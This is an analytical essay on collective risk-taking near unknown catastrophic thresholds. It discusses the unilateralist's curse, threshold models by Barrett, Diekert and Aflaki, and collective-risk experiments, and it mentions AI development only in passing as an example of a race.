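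So the excuse depends on what other people would do, and those who use it seldom check. Politicians often defend arms sales this way. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, gives the example of Philip Hammond, the British foreign secretary, who remarked that the Hong Kong police could have bought their tear gas from the United States. Christensen points out that an additional seller can still do harm, because competition lowers prices and lets the buyer afford more weapons. Even if another supplier later came to light, the seller had strong reasons to refuse if the evidence at the time suggested that nobody else was offering the same weapons in the same quantity or at the same price. Yousif, in *‘If we don’t sell them arms, someone else will’ is a myth*, adds that countries can change suppliers, but that doing so has considerable financial, tactical and strategic disadvantages.

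Even if someone else would take the same step later, the first actor is responsible for the loss added by taking it sooner. Suppose another actor is certain to take the step in five years, and the group discounts losses by 5% a year. Waiting reduces the group's expected loss from 20 to 15.7, so going now adds 4.3, about twice what the actor risks for itself. The added loss is larger if the delay would give safety research time to catch up. But a replacement may be more careless than the actor who stands aside, which strengthens the excuse that someone else would take the step anyway.

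Imitation is the hardest effect to measure. Glover discusses a scientist who accepts a job developing chemical weapons because another candidate would otherwise take it. Accepting makes the work slightly more respectable among colleagues, while refusing on principle slightly discredits it. Glover calls such effects spirals when they reinforce themselves, as when falling demand for a currency reduces confidence in it, which reduces demand further. He concedes that these effects do not always settle the matter, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may have a good case for taking the job.

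The objection "what if everyone did that?" is weaker than it seems when someone accepts a job that another person would otherwise take. Glover reports David Lyons's argument that a full description of the act has to include the fact that someone else would otherwise do it. If everyone accepted such jobs in cases where refusing would change nothing, their accepting would not change the outcome.

The excuse that others will go ahead anyway can also make itself true. Ten actors may each go ahead only because they expect the others to. Each is right about the others, and a single refusal would not help much, but the danger would vanish if all ten held back. Elon Musk once warned that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but later joined in developing it. If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to a book about superintelligent AI, quotes his reason: "it's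 happening whether I do it or not". The companion attributes only part of what AI companies do to this kind of reasoning, and gives more weight to optimism and to how normal extreme risks have become in the field.

### The unilateralist's curse

Optimism can lead a group into danger even if nobody is selfish. Suppose that each of the ten actors now counts everyone's losses as its own. A step that brings a gain of 10 still carries a true risk of 2%, so the group's expected loss is 20 and all ten should refuse. An actor will go ahead only if it believes that the risk is below 1%. (A selfish actor would go ahead at any estimate below 10%, and so needs no mistake at all.)

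If any actor can take a step that affects everyone, one such mistake is enough to cause harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful step to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The same formula applies to escapes from separate laboratories. When p is 10%, the chance is 41% for five actors and 65% for ten. This can happen even if no one is biased. Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors of optimism and pessimism are equally likely, and compare the result to an auction in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who has most overestimated the prize. The average of ten estimates may be very accurate, but whether anyone takes the step depends on the highest estimate.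 Other actors' excessive caution doesn't balance this out, because if the step is a good one, somebody else will take it.

In 1859 many landowners could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, who thought a few could do little harm, imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Similarly, the people who found AI companies tend to be those who are less worried about the risk. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that the people who worried in 2015 that superintelligence would be hard to control did not found OpenAI.

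The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one actor can block a step, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. Good proposals then fail too often, because the actor with the most pessimistic judgement decides the outcome.

In practice, actors rarely make independent errors, since they read the same studies and use similar models. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) works through the case of two beliefs, each with a 20% chance of being wrong.

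Suppose two actors each have a 20% chance of holding a wrong belief. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 36%, and the chance that both are wrong is 4%. If their errors always coincide, both chances are 20%. Shared errors therefore reduce the risk of disaster when a single mistake is enough to cause it, but increase the risk when both actors must be mistaken.

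The table applies this to the earlier example, in which each actor has a 10% chance of error. In the middle column, the actors have a 50% chance of all sharing a single judgement, and otherwise they judge independently.

| | Independent errors | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five errs | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| At least one of ten errs | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| Most of five err | 0.9% | 5.4% | 10% |

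The last row matters for the remedy. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make a majority vote less reliable.

### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors who can each act on behalf of the group should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. The obvious way to start is to pool the evidence, but this may be impractical if the actors don't know of one another, or self-defeating if the dangerous step is itself the release of information.

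*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum post, explains how an actor can also correct for the curse on its own. Suppose that a step is as likely to be good as bad, and that each of five actors judges it correctly 90% of the time. An actor with a favourable impression should notice that its choice matters only if nobody else goes ahead. If the others follow their own impressions, this happens only when all four judged the step to be bad. With four judgements against the step and one in favour, the chance that it is good is only 1 in 730.

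But if everyone reasoned this way and held back, an actor would learn nothing from the others' inaction and could trust its own impression again. The consistent solution is for actors with favourable impressions to go ahead only some of the time. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the chance that someone takes a harmful step then levels off at about 24% as the number of actors grows, instead of approaching certainty. This is still worse than the 10% error rate when one actor decides for all, and a majority vote does far better than either if the actors' errors are independent.

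Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people can manage such calculations, so they also suggest that actors defer to the group in what they do, even if they still disagree with it. Actors might follow existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. A conference at Asilomar the next year produced guidelines for resuming it.

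If only those able to take the step can vote on it, the vote may lean towards going ahead, because people who thought it a bad idea never acquired the means. Such a vote may also exclude almost everyone affected. A majority can also be less informative than it looks. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90% take their opinion from the same guru, so the majority reflects one person's judgement.

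The post objects that progress has often come from people who defied the majority, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. It argues that punishment, loyalty and habit already discourage independent action more than enough. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the historical record may favour unilateral action, though they suspect that its successes are easier to remember than its failures. An earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), also acknowledges that conformity can help harmful groups, such as a criminal cartel that any one of its bosses could break up by leaving.

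Institutions may make the principle unnecessary in many cases. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, considers a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should usually pass the drug on, because later trials are meant to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for new technologies, poorly regulated fields and rare but extreme disasters.

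The case for deferring to the group seems strongest at a catastrophic threshold. Societies could learn from most of the failures of past mavericks, so even a good overall record for mavericks is weak evidence about irreversible steps. But deference doesn't protect against an error that the whole group shares, and it doesn't correct the risk externality if the voters ignore losses to outsiders.

### What a survivor shows the others

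An actor's step can benefit the others as well as harm them. If the actor goes further and nothing happens, everyone learns that the new level is safe. An actor who ignores this benefit may explore too little.

Let r be the chance that a step causes a catastrophe, and b the value to each of the others of learning that the new level is safe. The step's expected effect on the other actors is

(N − 1) × [(1 − r)b − rX].

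A self-interested actor is too cautious when the step's expected net effect on each of the others is positive, and too bold when it is negative. The number of actors affects the size of the error but not its direction. With a 2% risk of catastrophe and a loss of 100 each, the effect becomes positive when b, the benefit to each other actor if no catastrophe occurs, is just over 2. If b is 5, an actor who would gain only 1 from the step refuses, although the group of ten would gain about 25. If b is 1, an actor who would gain 3 goes ahead, and the group loses about 8.

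Diekert includes both effects in the aquifer model. A user who pumps more gets the extra water immediately and alone, while all users share the danger and any increase in the safe level. In an example with a uniform prior from 0 to 100, a group would stop taking risks once it had a safe level of 38, whatever its size. Users acting separately would continue up to a level of 43 if there were two of them, 53 if there were five and 64 if there were ten, even if each expected the others to stop at the same point. In these figures, next year's water is worth only 0.8 times as much as this year's, a discount that Diekert chose to make the effect easy to see. At 0.95, the levels are 34 for the group and 43 for ten separate users. Diekert cannot rule out too little exploration in general, but in this example the shared danger always outweighs the shared information.

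Economists find the opposite pattern when a failed trial does no lasting harm to others. In the models of experimentation that Diekert uses for contrast, actors test an option whose quality they don't know, and everyone can see the results. Each prefers to let somebody else run the test, so the group often learns too slowly. Diekert also describes a model by Rob in which firms add capacity without knowing how much customers will buy. A firm that builds too much bears the loss alone, but its competitors also learn the size of the market, so competition slows learning.

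When one actor reaches a new level without causing a catastrophe, that information is most valuable if the others can move to the same level without adding to the danger. Actors who are behind can do this when the danger depends only on the furthest actor's level. The information is much less valuable if a catastrophe can come after a delay, or if each actor takes a separate risk, as laboratories do.

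## When does fear of the threshold restrain actors without an agreement?

Self-interested actors hold back from a threshold only if their own next step would put enough of their future at risk. In Barrett's climate model, countries are heading for catastrophe and have to pay to avoid it, and uncertainty about the threshold's location usually removes their restraint. In Diekert's aquifer model, by contrast, users stay safe by pumping no more than they already do, and they may hold back even though they have no idea where the threshold is.

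### A threshold that everyone can see

In Barrett's model, each of N countries chooses how far to cut its emissions. A cut of q costs cq²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Every unit brings a benefit b to every country because it slows gradual climate change. If the cuts add up to less than a critical total Q, each country also loses X.

Without the catastrophe, this is an ordinary prisoners' dilemma. A country cuts only b/c, the point at which another unit costs more than it returns to that country, although the group would want each to cut N times as much. The catastrophe can change the game. If all the others do their equal share of Q, a country does best by doing its share too, provided that

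X ≥ (c/2) × (Q/N − b/c)².

For the group as a whole, avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile if

X ≥ (c/2) × (Q/N − bN/c)².

Barrett gives an example with 20 countries, b and c equal to 1, and a catastrophe that is avoided only if cuts total at least 600, or 30 per country. The group should avoid the catastrophe if each country would otherwise lose at least 50. Countries acting separately can sustain the cuts only if each would otherwise lose at least 420.5. Between these figures, they face a prisoners' dilemma, because a country deciding whether to abandon its share ignores the ordinary benefits that its cuts bring to the other nineteen. Above 420.5, they face a coordination game in which, as Barrett puts it, "nature herself enforces" the cuts, because a country that falls even slightly short brings the whole loss on itself.

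If the threshold instead lies anywhere between 590 and 610, each country has to cut 30.5 to be certain of safety. This hardly affects the group, which still gains from avoiding the catastrophe if the loss to each country would be at least 55. But a country that cuts one unit less now adds only a one in twenty chance of catastrophe, rather than making it certain. It saves 30.5 in costs and gives up a benefit of 1, so it will do its full share only if X/20 is at least 29.5, which means a loss of at least 590. If the range is 550 to 650, the loss to each country must be at least 78 for the group to gain from avoiding the catastrophe, and at least 3,150 for an individual country to do its full share.

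These individual figures follow from Barrett's formula for a country's best response. The table in the same article instead gives 8,703 and 9,923, which don't fit the formula and seem to exaggerate the harm done by a narrow range. With either set of figures, a little uncertainty barely changes what the countries should do together but greatly raises the loss needed to make them do it separately.

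Countries are more likely to show restraint when the threshold's possible range has a definite upper end, because they can still aim for a total that guarantees safety. No total guarantees safety under a bell-shaped prior, and Barrett finds that countries acting separately then usually behave almost as if no catastrophe could happen, unless the loss is very large, there are few countries and the uncertainty is small. This result depends little on how much weight the prior gives to extreme locations. Countries that are uncertain about the threshold can even want larger joint cuts than they would if they knew its location, yet make smaller ones.

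### The dividing line

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, derive a simple rule for how uncertain the threshold's location can be before fear of it no longer restrains actors. In their model, an actor can first make some cheap cuts, which are not enough to avoid the catastrophe, and then more expensive ones at a constant c per unit. Each unit returns b to the actor itself. The threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width w.

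Imagine that everyone is contributing enough for the total to reach the top of the range. An actor who withholds one costly unit saves c and gives up b. It also raises the chance of catastrophe by 1/w, at an expected cost to itself of X/w. It has no reason to withhold the unit if X/w is at least c − b, or in other words if

w ≤ X / (c − b).

With a loss of 15, a cost of 1 and a private benefit of 0.05, the dividing line is 15/0.95, or about 15.8. It depends on how much each actor could lose, not on the size of the group.

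In the example, ten actors can each contribute up to ten cheap units at 0.1 each and ten costly units at 1 each. If the threshold lies somewhere between 145 and 155, withholding a costly unit saves an actor 0.95 after the lost benefit but adds a 10% chance of losing 15, an expected loss of 1.5, so the actor contributes. If the range is 140 to 160, the added chance is 5% and the expected loss is 0.75, so the actor withholds the unit. The group would still gain from that unit, which costs 1 but reduces the ten actors' combined expected loss by 7.5 and returns 0.5 in ordinary benefits.

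Once actors stop supplying the costly units, they stop supplying the cheap ones too. Ten actors who supply only their cheap units reach a total of 100, far short of 140, so the catastrophe is certain. A cheap unit then returns only 0.05 to an actor who paid 0.1 for it, so contributions fall to zero and each actor loses 15. If all ten had supplied 16 units each, each would have paid 7 and received 8 in ordinary benefits, ending up 16 better off than in the catastrophe.

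Contributing nothing is an equilibrium on both sides of the line, even when everyone knows exactly where the threshold is. One actor can supply at most 20 units, which is too little to prevent the catastrophe alone, so its contribution achieves nothing if the others give nothing. Being on the good side of the line makes a safe equilibrium possible but does not guarantee it. In a laboratory test, however, student groups changed their behaviour sharply near the predicted point.

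Under this rule, research that narrows the range of possible thresholds may not change behavior unless the remaining range is small enough. In this example, narrowing the range from 60 units to 20 gives self-interested actors no new reason to contribute, whereas narrowing it from 20 to 15 may be enough to prevent the catastrophe. Money might be better spent on making the costly measure cheaper. With a range of 20, the safe equilibrium returns if the price per unit falls from 1 to 0.8. It also returns if the loss rises from 15 to 19, but that would make a catastrophe worse. *Climate change, tipping points, and economics* (2024) likewise concludes that a Nash equilibrium can prevent the catastrophe if the loss is large enough and the uncertainty about the threshold is not too large.

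### When wider uncertainty brings more effort

Uncertainty can also increase effort. Inside the dividing line, widening the range raises the total that guarantees safety from 150 to 155, and contributing that much is still an equilibrium. *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty* (McBride 2004), a working paper that became a journal article in 2006, explains when to expect this. Its examples are a petition for a traffic light and a coup whose plotters don't know how much support they need, but the reasoning applies equally to preventing a loss.

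In McBride's model each actor either contributes, at a cost c, or doesn't. If enough contribute, everyone gains v. A contribution matters only if it is pivotal, meaning that the effort would fail without it. When C actors contribute, each of them is pivotal if the threshold is exactly C. Writing f(C) for the probability of that, C contributions form an equilibrium if

f(C) ≥ c/v ≥ f(C + 1).

The left-hand side keeps the contributors from dropping out, and the right-hand side keeps anyone else from joining. This is the same test as the dividing line, with c/v as the cost relative to the stake and f(C) in place of 1/w.

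This example has ten actors and compares two priors with the same average. Under the narrow prior, the threshold is 4, 5 or 6 contributions, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Under the wide prior, it can be any whole number from 2 to 8, with probabilities that rise steadily from 1/16 at 2 to 4/16 at 5 and fall back to 1/16 at 8. The table shows the largest equilibrium in each case and its chance of success.

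| Value of success, if contributing costs 1 | Narrow prior | Wide prior |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 contribute, 100% | 8 contribute, 100% |
| 10 | 6 contribute, 100% | 7 contribute, 94% |
| 5 | 6 contribute, 100% | 5 contribute, 63% |
| 3 | 5 contribute, 75% | none contribute, 0% |

Spreading out the prior moves probability from the middle to the edges. When success is worth 20, even a one in sixteen chance of being pivotal justifies contributing, so actors keep contributing further from the middle. When success is worth only 3, an actor needs at least a one in three chance of being pivotal, which nobody ever has under the wide prior. More contributions do not always mean more safety, since in the second row an additional actor contributes but the chance of success falls.

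The same shift from caution to boldness appears when actors take from a resource instead of contributing to its protection. Aflaki (2010), in *The Effect of Environmental Uncertainty on the Tragedy of the Commons*, analyses a game in which users simultaneously make one request each from a resource of unknown size. In the basic version, they all get nothing if their combined requests exceed that size. If the size is equally likely to lie anywhere between α and β, and users care only about their average result, each of n users requests the larger of α/n and β/(n + 1).

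If five users share a resource known to be of size 500, they can share all 500. If they know only that its size lies between 460 and 540, they limit their total request to 460, which is certainly safe. If the range is 400 to 600, they request 500 in total and have a 50% chance of destroying the resource, whereas a single owner would request 400. If the range is 300 to 700, they request 583 and have a 71% chance of destroying it, whereas a single owner would request 350. The five users request more than a single owner in these last two cases because of the risk externality.

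Aflaki shows that how uncertainty about the limit affects total use depends on how abruptly the resource fails. If exceeding the limit reduces everyone's share gradually enough, wider uncertainty lowers total use, even when users are already taking some risk.

### Not knowing the odds

Ambiguity may have the opposite effect from ordinary threshold uncertainty. Aflaki represents ambiguity by several possible priors. For example, the size of the resource might be equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and an upper limit, but that limit could be anything from 400 to 600. Users who are indifferent to ambiguity average over these priors, and their total use rises slightly as the ambiguity grows.

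Users who dislike ambiguity give more weight to the unfavourable priors, and in the extreme case they plan for the worst one. They therefore request less when they know less about the threshold. Five users who plan for the worst prior would request 417 in total if they knew the upper end to be 500, but only 333 if it could be as low as 400, and 250 if it could be as low as 300.

There is good evidence that individuals avoid gambles with unknown odds, at least when they stand to gain, but Aflaki acknowledges that the evidence for strategic situations is less settled. The result also requires that restraint be the best response to the worst case. In a game like Barrett's, a pessimistic country might plan for a threshold that no feasible cut can avoid, and then it has no reason to cut. Ambiguity therefore seems more likely to help when caution means taking less than when it means paying more.

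### Stopping at a level already known to be safe

The users of Diekert's aquifer can avoid crossing the threshold without contributing anything, if each of them is content with the amount they already know to be safe.

Users move up from the present level either once or never. A user who stays at that level for a year learns nothing about where the threshold is and faces the same choice the next year. If a step were worth taking then, it would have been worth more now, so a user who decides to wait is deciding to stay for good. Splitting the step into smaller ones doesn't help, because the total risk stays the same. The same reasoning applies to each of several users who expect the others to take a single step.

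A simple case shows how far the users go. The threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and the reservoir yields 100 units a year. Water next year is worth β = 0.95 times as much as water now, and each unit is worth as much to a user as the one before. All later years together are then worth β/(1 − β) = 19 times as much as this year. The users start from a safe level s and raise the total to T.

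One more unit gives the user who takes it a full unit this year. If the aquifer survives, the higher safe level also gives that user 1/N of a unit in every later year. But the extra unit adds a chance of 1/(100 − s) of crossing the threshold, which would cost the user T/N in every later year. The user stops where these effects balance:

1 + [β / (1 − β)] × (1/N) × [(100 − T) − T] / (100 − s) = 0.

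Solving for T gives

T = 50 + N(1 − β)(100 − s) / (2β).

The results below are for a start at zero. The last column is the total expected water for all users, in units of this year's water.

| Users | Level they go to | Chance that the aquifer survives | Expected total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 47% | 526 |
| 5 | 63 | 37% | 505 |
| 10 | 76 | 24% | 420 |

Even a single owner accepts a more than 50% risk of catastrophe, because someone who starts with no safe water has nothing to lose. As the number of users increases, the risk externality grows and they use more water. With 19 users, the formula gives a level of 100, which means they drain the reservoir at once. More patient users take less, and ten users with a β of 0.99 go only to a level of 55.

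The result is different when the users already have something to protect. The next table shows how large a step they take from different safe levels.

| Safe level so far | One owner | Five users | Ten users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 63 | 76 |
| 20 | 32 | 41 | 51 |
| 40 | 12 | 18 | 26 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The step shrinks for two reasons. Users with a higher safe level would lose more by crossing the threshold, and under this prior each further unit is also more likely to cross it. A single owner stops exploring altogether from a safe level of about 51, five users from 56 and ten from 60. (The stopping levels in Diekert's own example with the same discount are lower, because there each extra unit of water is worth less to a user than the one before.)

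Fear of the threshold fully restrains ten separate users once they know that about 60 units are safe. A single owner would also stay at that level, so acting separately leaves them no worse off. If the known safe level is between 51 and 60 units, separate users take a risk that they would refuse as a group. If it is below 51, the group should also go beyond it, but separate users go too far.

Uncertainty still makes the aquifer less likely to survive here. If the ten users learned the threshold before making any decision, holding at it would be an equilibrium whenever it was above about 34. That would save the aquifer in about 66% of cases, compared with 24% when they have to guess. Diekert and Barrett therefore agree that uncertainty usually leads to more dangerous behaviour, but disagree about whether it removes all restraint.

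### A cautious and an aggressive equilibrium

Those tables describe only the cautious equilibrium, in which each user expects the others to be careful. As in the two-user game with a known threshold, there is always an aggressive equilibrium too, in which all users drain the reservoir because they expect the others to. If ten users drain it at the start, each gets 10 units and nothing afterwards, compared with an expected 42 units each in the cautious equilibrium.

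The catastrophe happens only once, so users can't learn from experience to trust one another to be cautious. Diekert therefore asks how sure a user must be that the others will drain the reservoir before draining it becomes the better choice. In an example with ten users, caution is still better over a wide range of safe levels, even if there is a 50% chance that all the others will drain the reservoir.

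In the linear case, the cautious equilibrium looks even stronger. Suppose ten users have a safe level of 65 units, or 6.5 each. A cautious user gets 130 in total if the others are also cautious, and 6.5 if they drain the reservoir. A user who drains it gets 41.5 if the others are cautious, and 10 if they drain it too. Caution is the better choice unless the chance that the others will drain the reservoir is above 96%.

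But this calculation treats the other nine users as a bloc. If each of them decides independently, a single aggressive user is enough to ruin the aquifer for everyone. Caution stops being the better choice once each of the others has about a 21% chance of draining it. A user may therefore think each of the others is probably reliable and still do best by draining the aquifer first. This makes the cautious equilibrium much more fragile than it is under the bloc assumption, and it becomes more fragile as the number of users grows.

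### Why the theories disagree

Diekert attributes the contrast with Barrett and Aflaki mainly to time. Their models allow a single decision, while the aquifer's users risk all their future water. In Aflaki's one-off game, if the size of the resource is equally likely to be anywhere between a known safe level and 100, ten users would be content with the safe level only if it was at least 91. In the repeated game, a safe level of 60 is enough.

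Time can't be the whole explanation, because the loss X in Barrett's model already includes the distant future, so his countries also have a great deal at stake. But they will pass the threshold if they carry on as usual, and they have no safe level to stay at. They have to pay for every unit of protection, and their payments don't reduce the danger at all until the total reaches the range in which the threshold may lie. The aquifer's users already have a known safe level, and each can stay within it by giving up only the extra water. An unknown threshold is a much better deterrent for actors who have not yet entered the dangerous range than for actors who must pay to get out of it. A fishery that has kept its catch at a harmless level may resemble the aquifer.

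The aquifer example also assumes that the damage is the same however far the users overshoot. Diekert considers another case, in which crossing the threshold stops the resource from refilling and the users have to live on whatever is left, so a larger overshoot leaves them with less. A single owner with a discount factor of 0.95 then explores in several steps. Two separate users with the same discount factor still take one large step, and they explore gradually only at discount factors of about 0.998 or higher. Neither takes full account of the extra damage that an overshoot does to the other, so acting separately makes them go too fast as well as too far.

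Gradual exploration is also the usual result in climate economics. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) models a planner whose policy affects the chance of crossing a threshold, the welfare that remains afterwards and what the planner learns about the trigger. In its simulations, possible tipping points raise the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45%. Diekert argues that learning takes several periods in Lemoine and Traeger's climate work because the damage grows with the overshoot and because an economy cannot replace its capital immediately, which limits the size of each step.

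A limit of this kind can make catastrophe less likely. If the ten aquifer users can raise their total by no more than 5 units a year, they will stop at about 60.5 instead of 76, and the chance that the aquifer survives rises from 24% to 39%. The limit works by making the users reconsider at each level, when they have more to lose than they had at the start. It doesn't make any stretch of the range safer. Users who have safely reached 75 face a 4% risk that the next unit will cross the threshold. When users jump from zero to 76, that same unit has only a 1% chance of being the one that crosses it, partly because an earlier unit may already have done so.

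The cautious equilibrium also needs a danger that the users can control. Diekert notes that when a catastrophe may strike whatever they do, the threat can make them less careful, because they have less reason to save for a future that may not come. In the linear case, an outside hazard of 5% a year has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to about 0.90. Ten users who start from zero then drain the reservoir at once. With a safe level to protect, they stop exploring only from about 68, instead of 60. (A delay between crossing the threshold and the catastrophe leaves the once-or-never pattern intact, though it makes the step itself more tempting.)

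The aquifer's users also don't compete for the stock, since it refills every year. Diekert contrasts this with a mine whose shafts may collapse if the firms extract too much in one year. Fear of a collapse can limit extraction at first. Once the ore runs low enough that the firms would extract less than the safe amount each year anyway, the threat no longer slows depletion. The threshold can leave the firms better off than having no threshold, as long as their first step doesn't cause the collapse, but it doesn't lead to the best use of the mine.

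All the users are also identical. A user with half the water would bear half the loss and should be more careful than one with a tenth. Users with different priors might disagree about whether to explore at all, which would reintroduce the unilateralist's curse. Separate actors can also be too cautious. Li and colleagues describe a model of shared pasture in which cattle owners may graze too many animals, or may be so anxious to avoid a collapse that they graze too few.

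Schmidt (2017), in *Dynamic cooperation with tipping points in the climate system*, models countries that must pay to avoid a catastrophe and have many periods in which to do it. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply within each period, so spreading the cuts over several periods is much cheaper. With a cost of q²/2 per period, for example, cutting 10 units in one period costs 50, while cutting 2 units in each of five periods costs 10. Countries that cooperate can start early and share the saving, but those that act alone tend to wait until the last minute, each hoping that others will make the cuts.

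That saving gives them a reason to cooperate even when uncertainty about the threshold has weakened the deterrent. Schmidt finds that cooperation often improves the outcome substantially, and that countries sometimes form a coalition just large enough for its members to find it worthwhile to avoid the catastrophe. In *Coordinating to avoid the catastrophe*, Bühl and Schmidt (2020) describe a similar coalition, just large enough to give the world some chance of avoiding catastrophe. The members of such a coalition are motivated both by fear of the threshold and by the gain from sharing out the effort over time.

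## What do people do in experiments with known and unknown thresholds?

Researchers have tested these predictions by giving small groups real money, which they keep or lose depending on whether they cross a threshold. In most of the games, the threshold is a minimum total contribution, and the catastrophe occurs if the group contributes less. Groups usually succeed when they know the threshold and can exchange plans beforehand. When they don't know it, players still tend to contribute more than self-interested players would be expected to, but often too little to prevent the loss.

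### The standard game

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game on which many later experiments build. Six players each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, every player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, and everyone then sees what the others paid. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, the players keep whatever money they have left. If it holds less, they lose all that money with a probability they know from the start. If all six players pay an equal share of €2 every round, they reach the target exactly and each keeps €20.

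When the probability of loss was 90%, five of the ten groups reached the target. At 50% only one group did, and at 10% none did. The last two results aren't simply failures of cooperation, because on average reaching the target only breaks even at a 50% risk and leaves players worse off at 10%. If nobody pays, each player ends up with an average of €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%.

When the risk of loss was 90%, contributing enough to reach the target was clearly worthwhile, but half the groups failed to do so. "All groups should have made it," Milinski told the news agency IPS, which attributed the failures to players who stopped contributing in the hope that others would make up the difference. Most groups missed the target by a small margin, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*. A near miss is the worst result, because the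 players have contributed almost the full amount and still face the loss.

These players could not discuss a plan. Later versions kept the €120 target but let players propose a group total before the first and sixth rounds. Groups that fell short lost 90% of their remaining money for certain. In a German experiment, all ten groups with a known target reached it (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014, *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*). Nine of ten did so in an Australian experiment (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*). The average loss from failure was the same as in the original 90% condition, so the proposals probably explain much of the improvement, though a certain loss may also frighten people more than a probable one.

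### Uncertain damage and uncertain location

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* tested Barrett's distinction between uncertainty about the damage and uncertainty about the threshold's location on 400 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips and ten expensive ones, with the same costs and benefits (now in euros) as in the earlier example of ten actors. If the group bought too few, each player lost €15 on average. The players first proposed a group total and made individual pledges, neither of them binding, and then made one binding decision. The instructions did not mention climate change, and a computerised spinning wheel determined any uncertain values.

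| What the players knew | Average group total | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Of the twenty groups that didn't know the threshold, only four contributed enough to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The best chance among them was 20%, and all four lost when the wheel was spun. In both groups that failed with a known threshold and a known loss, one player contributed far less than they had pledged, and the other nine had left too little margin to cover the gap.

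Barrett and Dannenberg then looked for the dividing line, which their theory predicts at a range of about 15.8 chips for these prices and losses. They tested five ranges centred on 150 with 500 students, again in groups of ten.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
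| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30% chance of escaping, while no group in the third row had any. The success rate drops sharply where the theory predicts, but the share of players who keep their word falls much more gradually. With a range of 140 to 160, more than half still kept it. A group of ten needs nearly all its members to contribute well above the cheap chips, so a moderate drop in that share is enough to leave the group with no chance of escaping.

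The theory also predicts that contributions drop to zero beyond the dividing line, but they didn't. As the range widened, individual contributions moved towards either zero or ten, the number of cheap chips. Many players seem to have settled for a contribution that cost them little. Their answers to a questionnaire suggest that inside the dividing line they pledged what they meant to give, while outside it they pledged mainly to encourage the others.

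The two studies report the same figures for a threshold of exactly 150 and for the widest range, including the share of players who broke their pledges. These figures appear to come from the same twenty groups, so the later study doesn't independently confirm the contrast between a known threshold and a very uncertain one. Its new evidence comes from the three intermediate ranges.

*Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports the same figures again and adds 100 students who faced no threshold. Their groups contributed 49 chips on average, compared with 77 under the uncertain threshold. The uncertain threshold therefore raised contributions by more than half. Nine of the ten groups that faced it were still certain to suffer the catastrophe, though the additional chips brought ordinary benefits.

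### When the players don't know the odds

In the German experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues, some groups knew that the threshold could take any of thirteen values from €0 to €240, all equally likely. Other groups faced ambiguity, meaning that neither they nor the experimenters knew the odds during the game. For these groups, one student, alone in another room and unaware of the purpose, distributed 52 balls among the thirteen values in any way they chose, and a draw from those balls later determined the threshold.

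Groups that knew the threshold contributed an average of €121. The average fell to €101 when groups knew only the odds of each possible threshold, and to €83 when they didn't know the odds either. If the threshold had been €120, its expected value, two of the ten groups with known odds would have reached it, and none of the groups with unknown odds would have.

The middle result is better than it looks. With thirteen equally likely thresholds, a group's expected earnings are highest when it contributes only €100 in total, which averts the loss 46% of the time. Paying more leaves the players with less money to protect. On average, these groups contributed roughly that amount, whereas purely self-interested players would have stopped at €40 or less. The problem was that totals varied widely between groups, from €58 to €122, and from €26 to €118 under ambiguity.

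High early payments mattered more when players knew less about the threshold. Under ambiguity, the group with the lowest final total had paid €6 in the first round, and the group with the highest had paid €14. About 40% of the players facing ambiguity said they had cut their payments because others paid little, compared with 3% of those who knew the threshold. Proposals about the group total cost nothing to make and predicted little. An early payment gave the other players some evidence that their own money would not be wasted.

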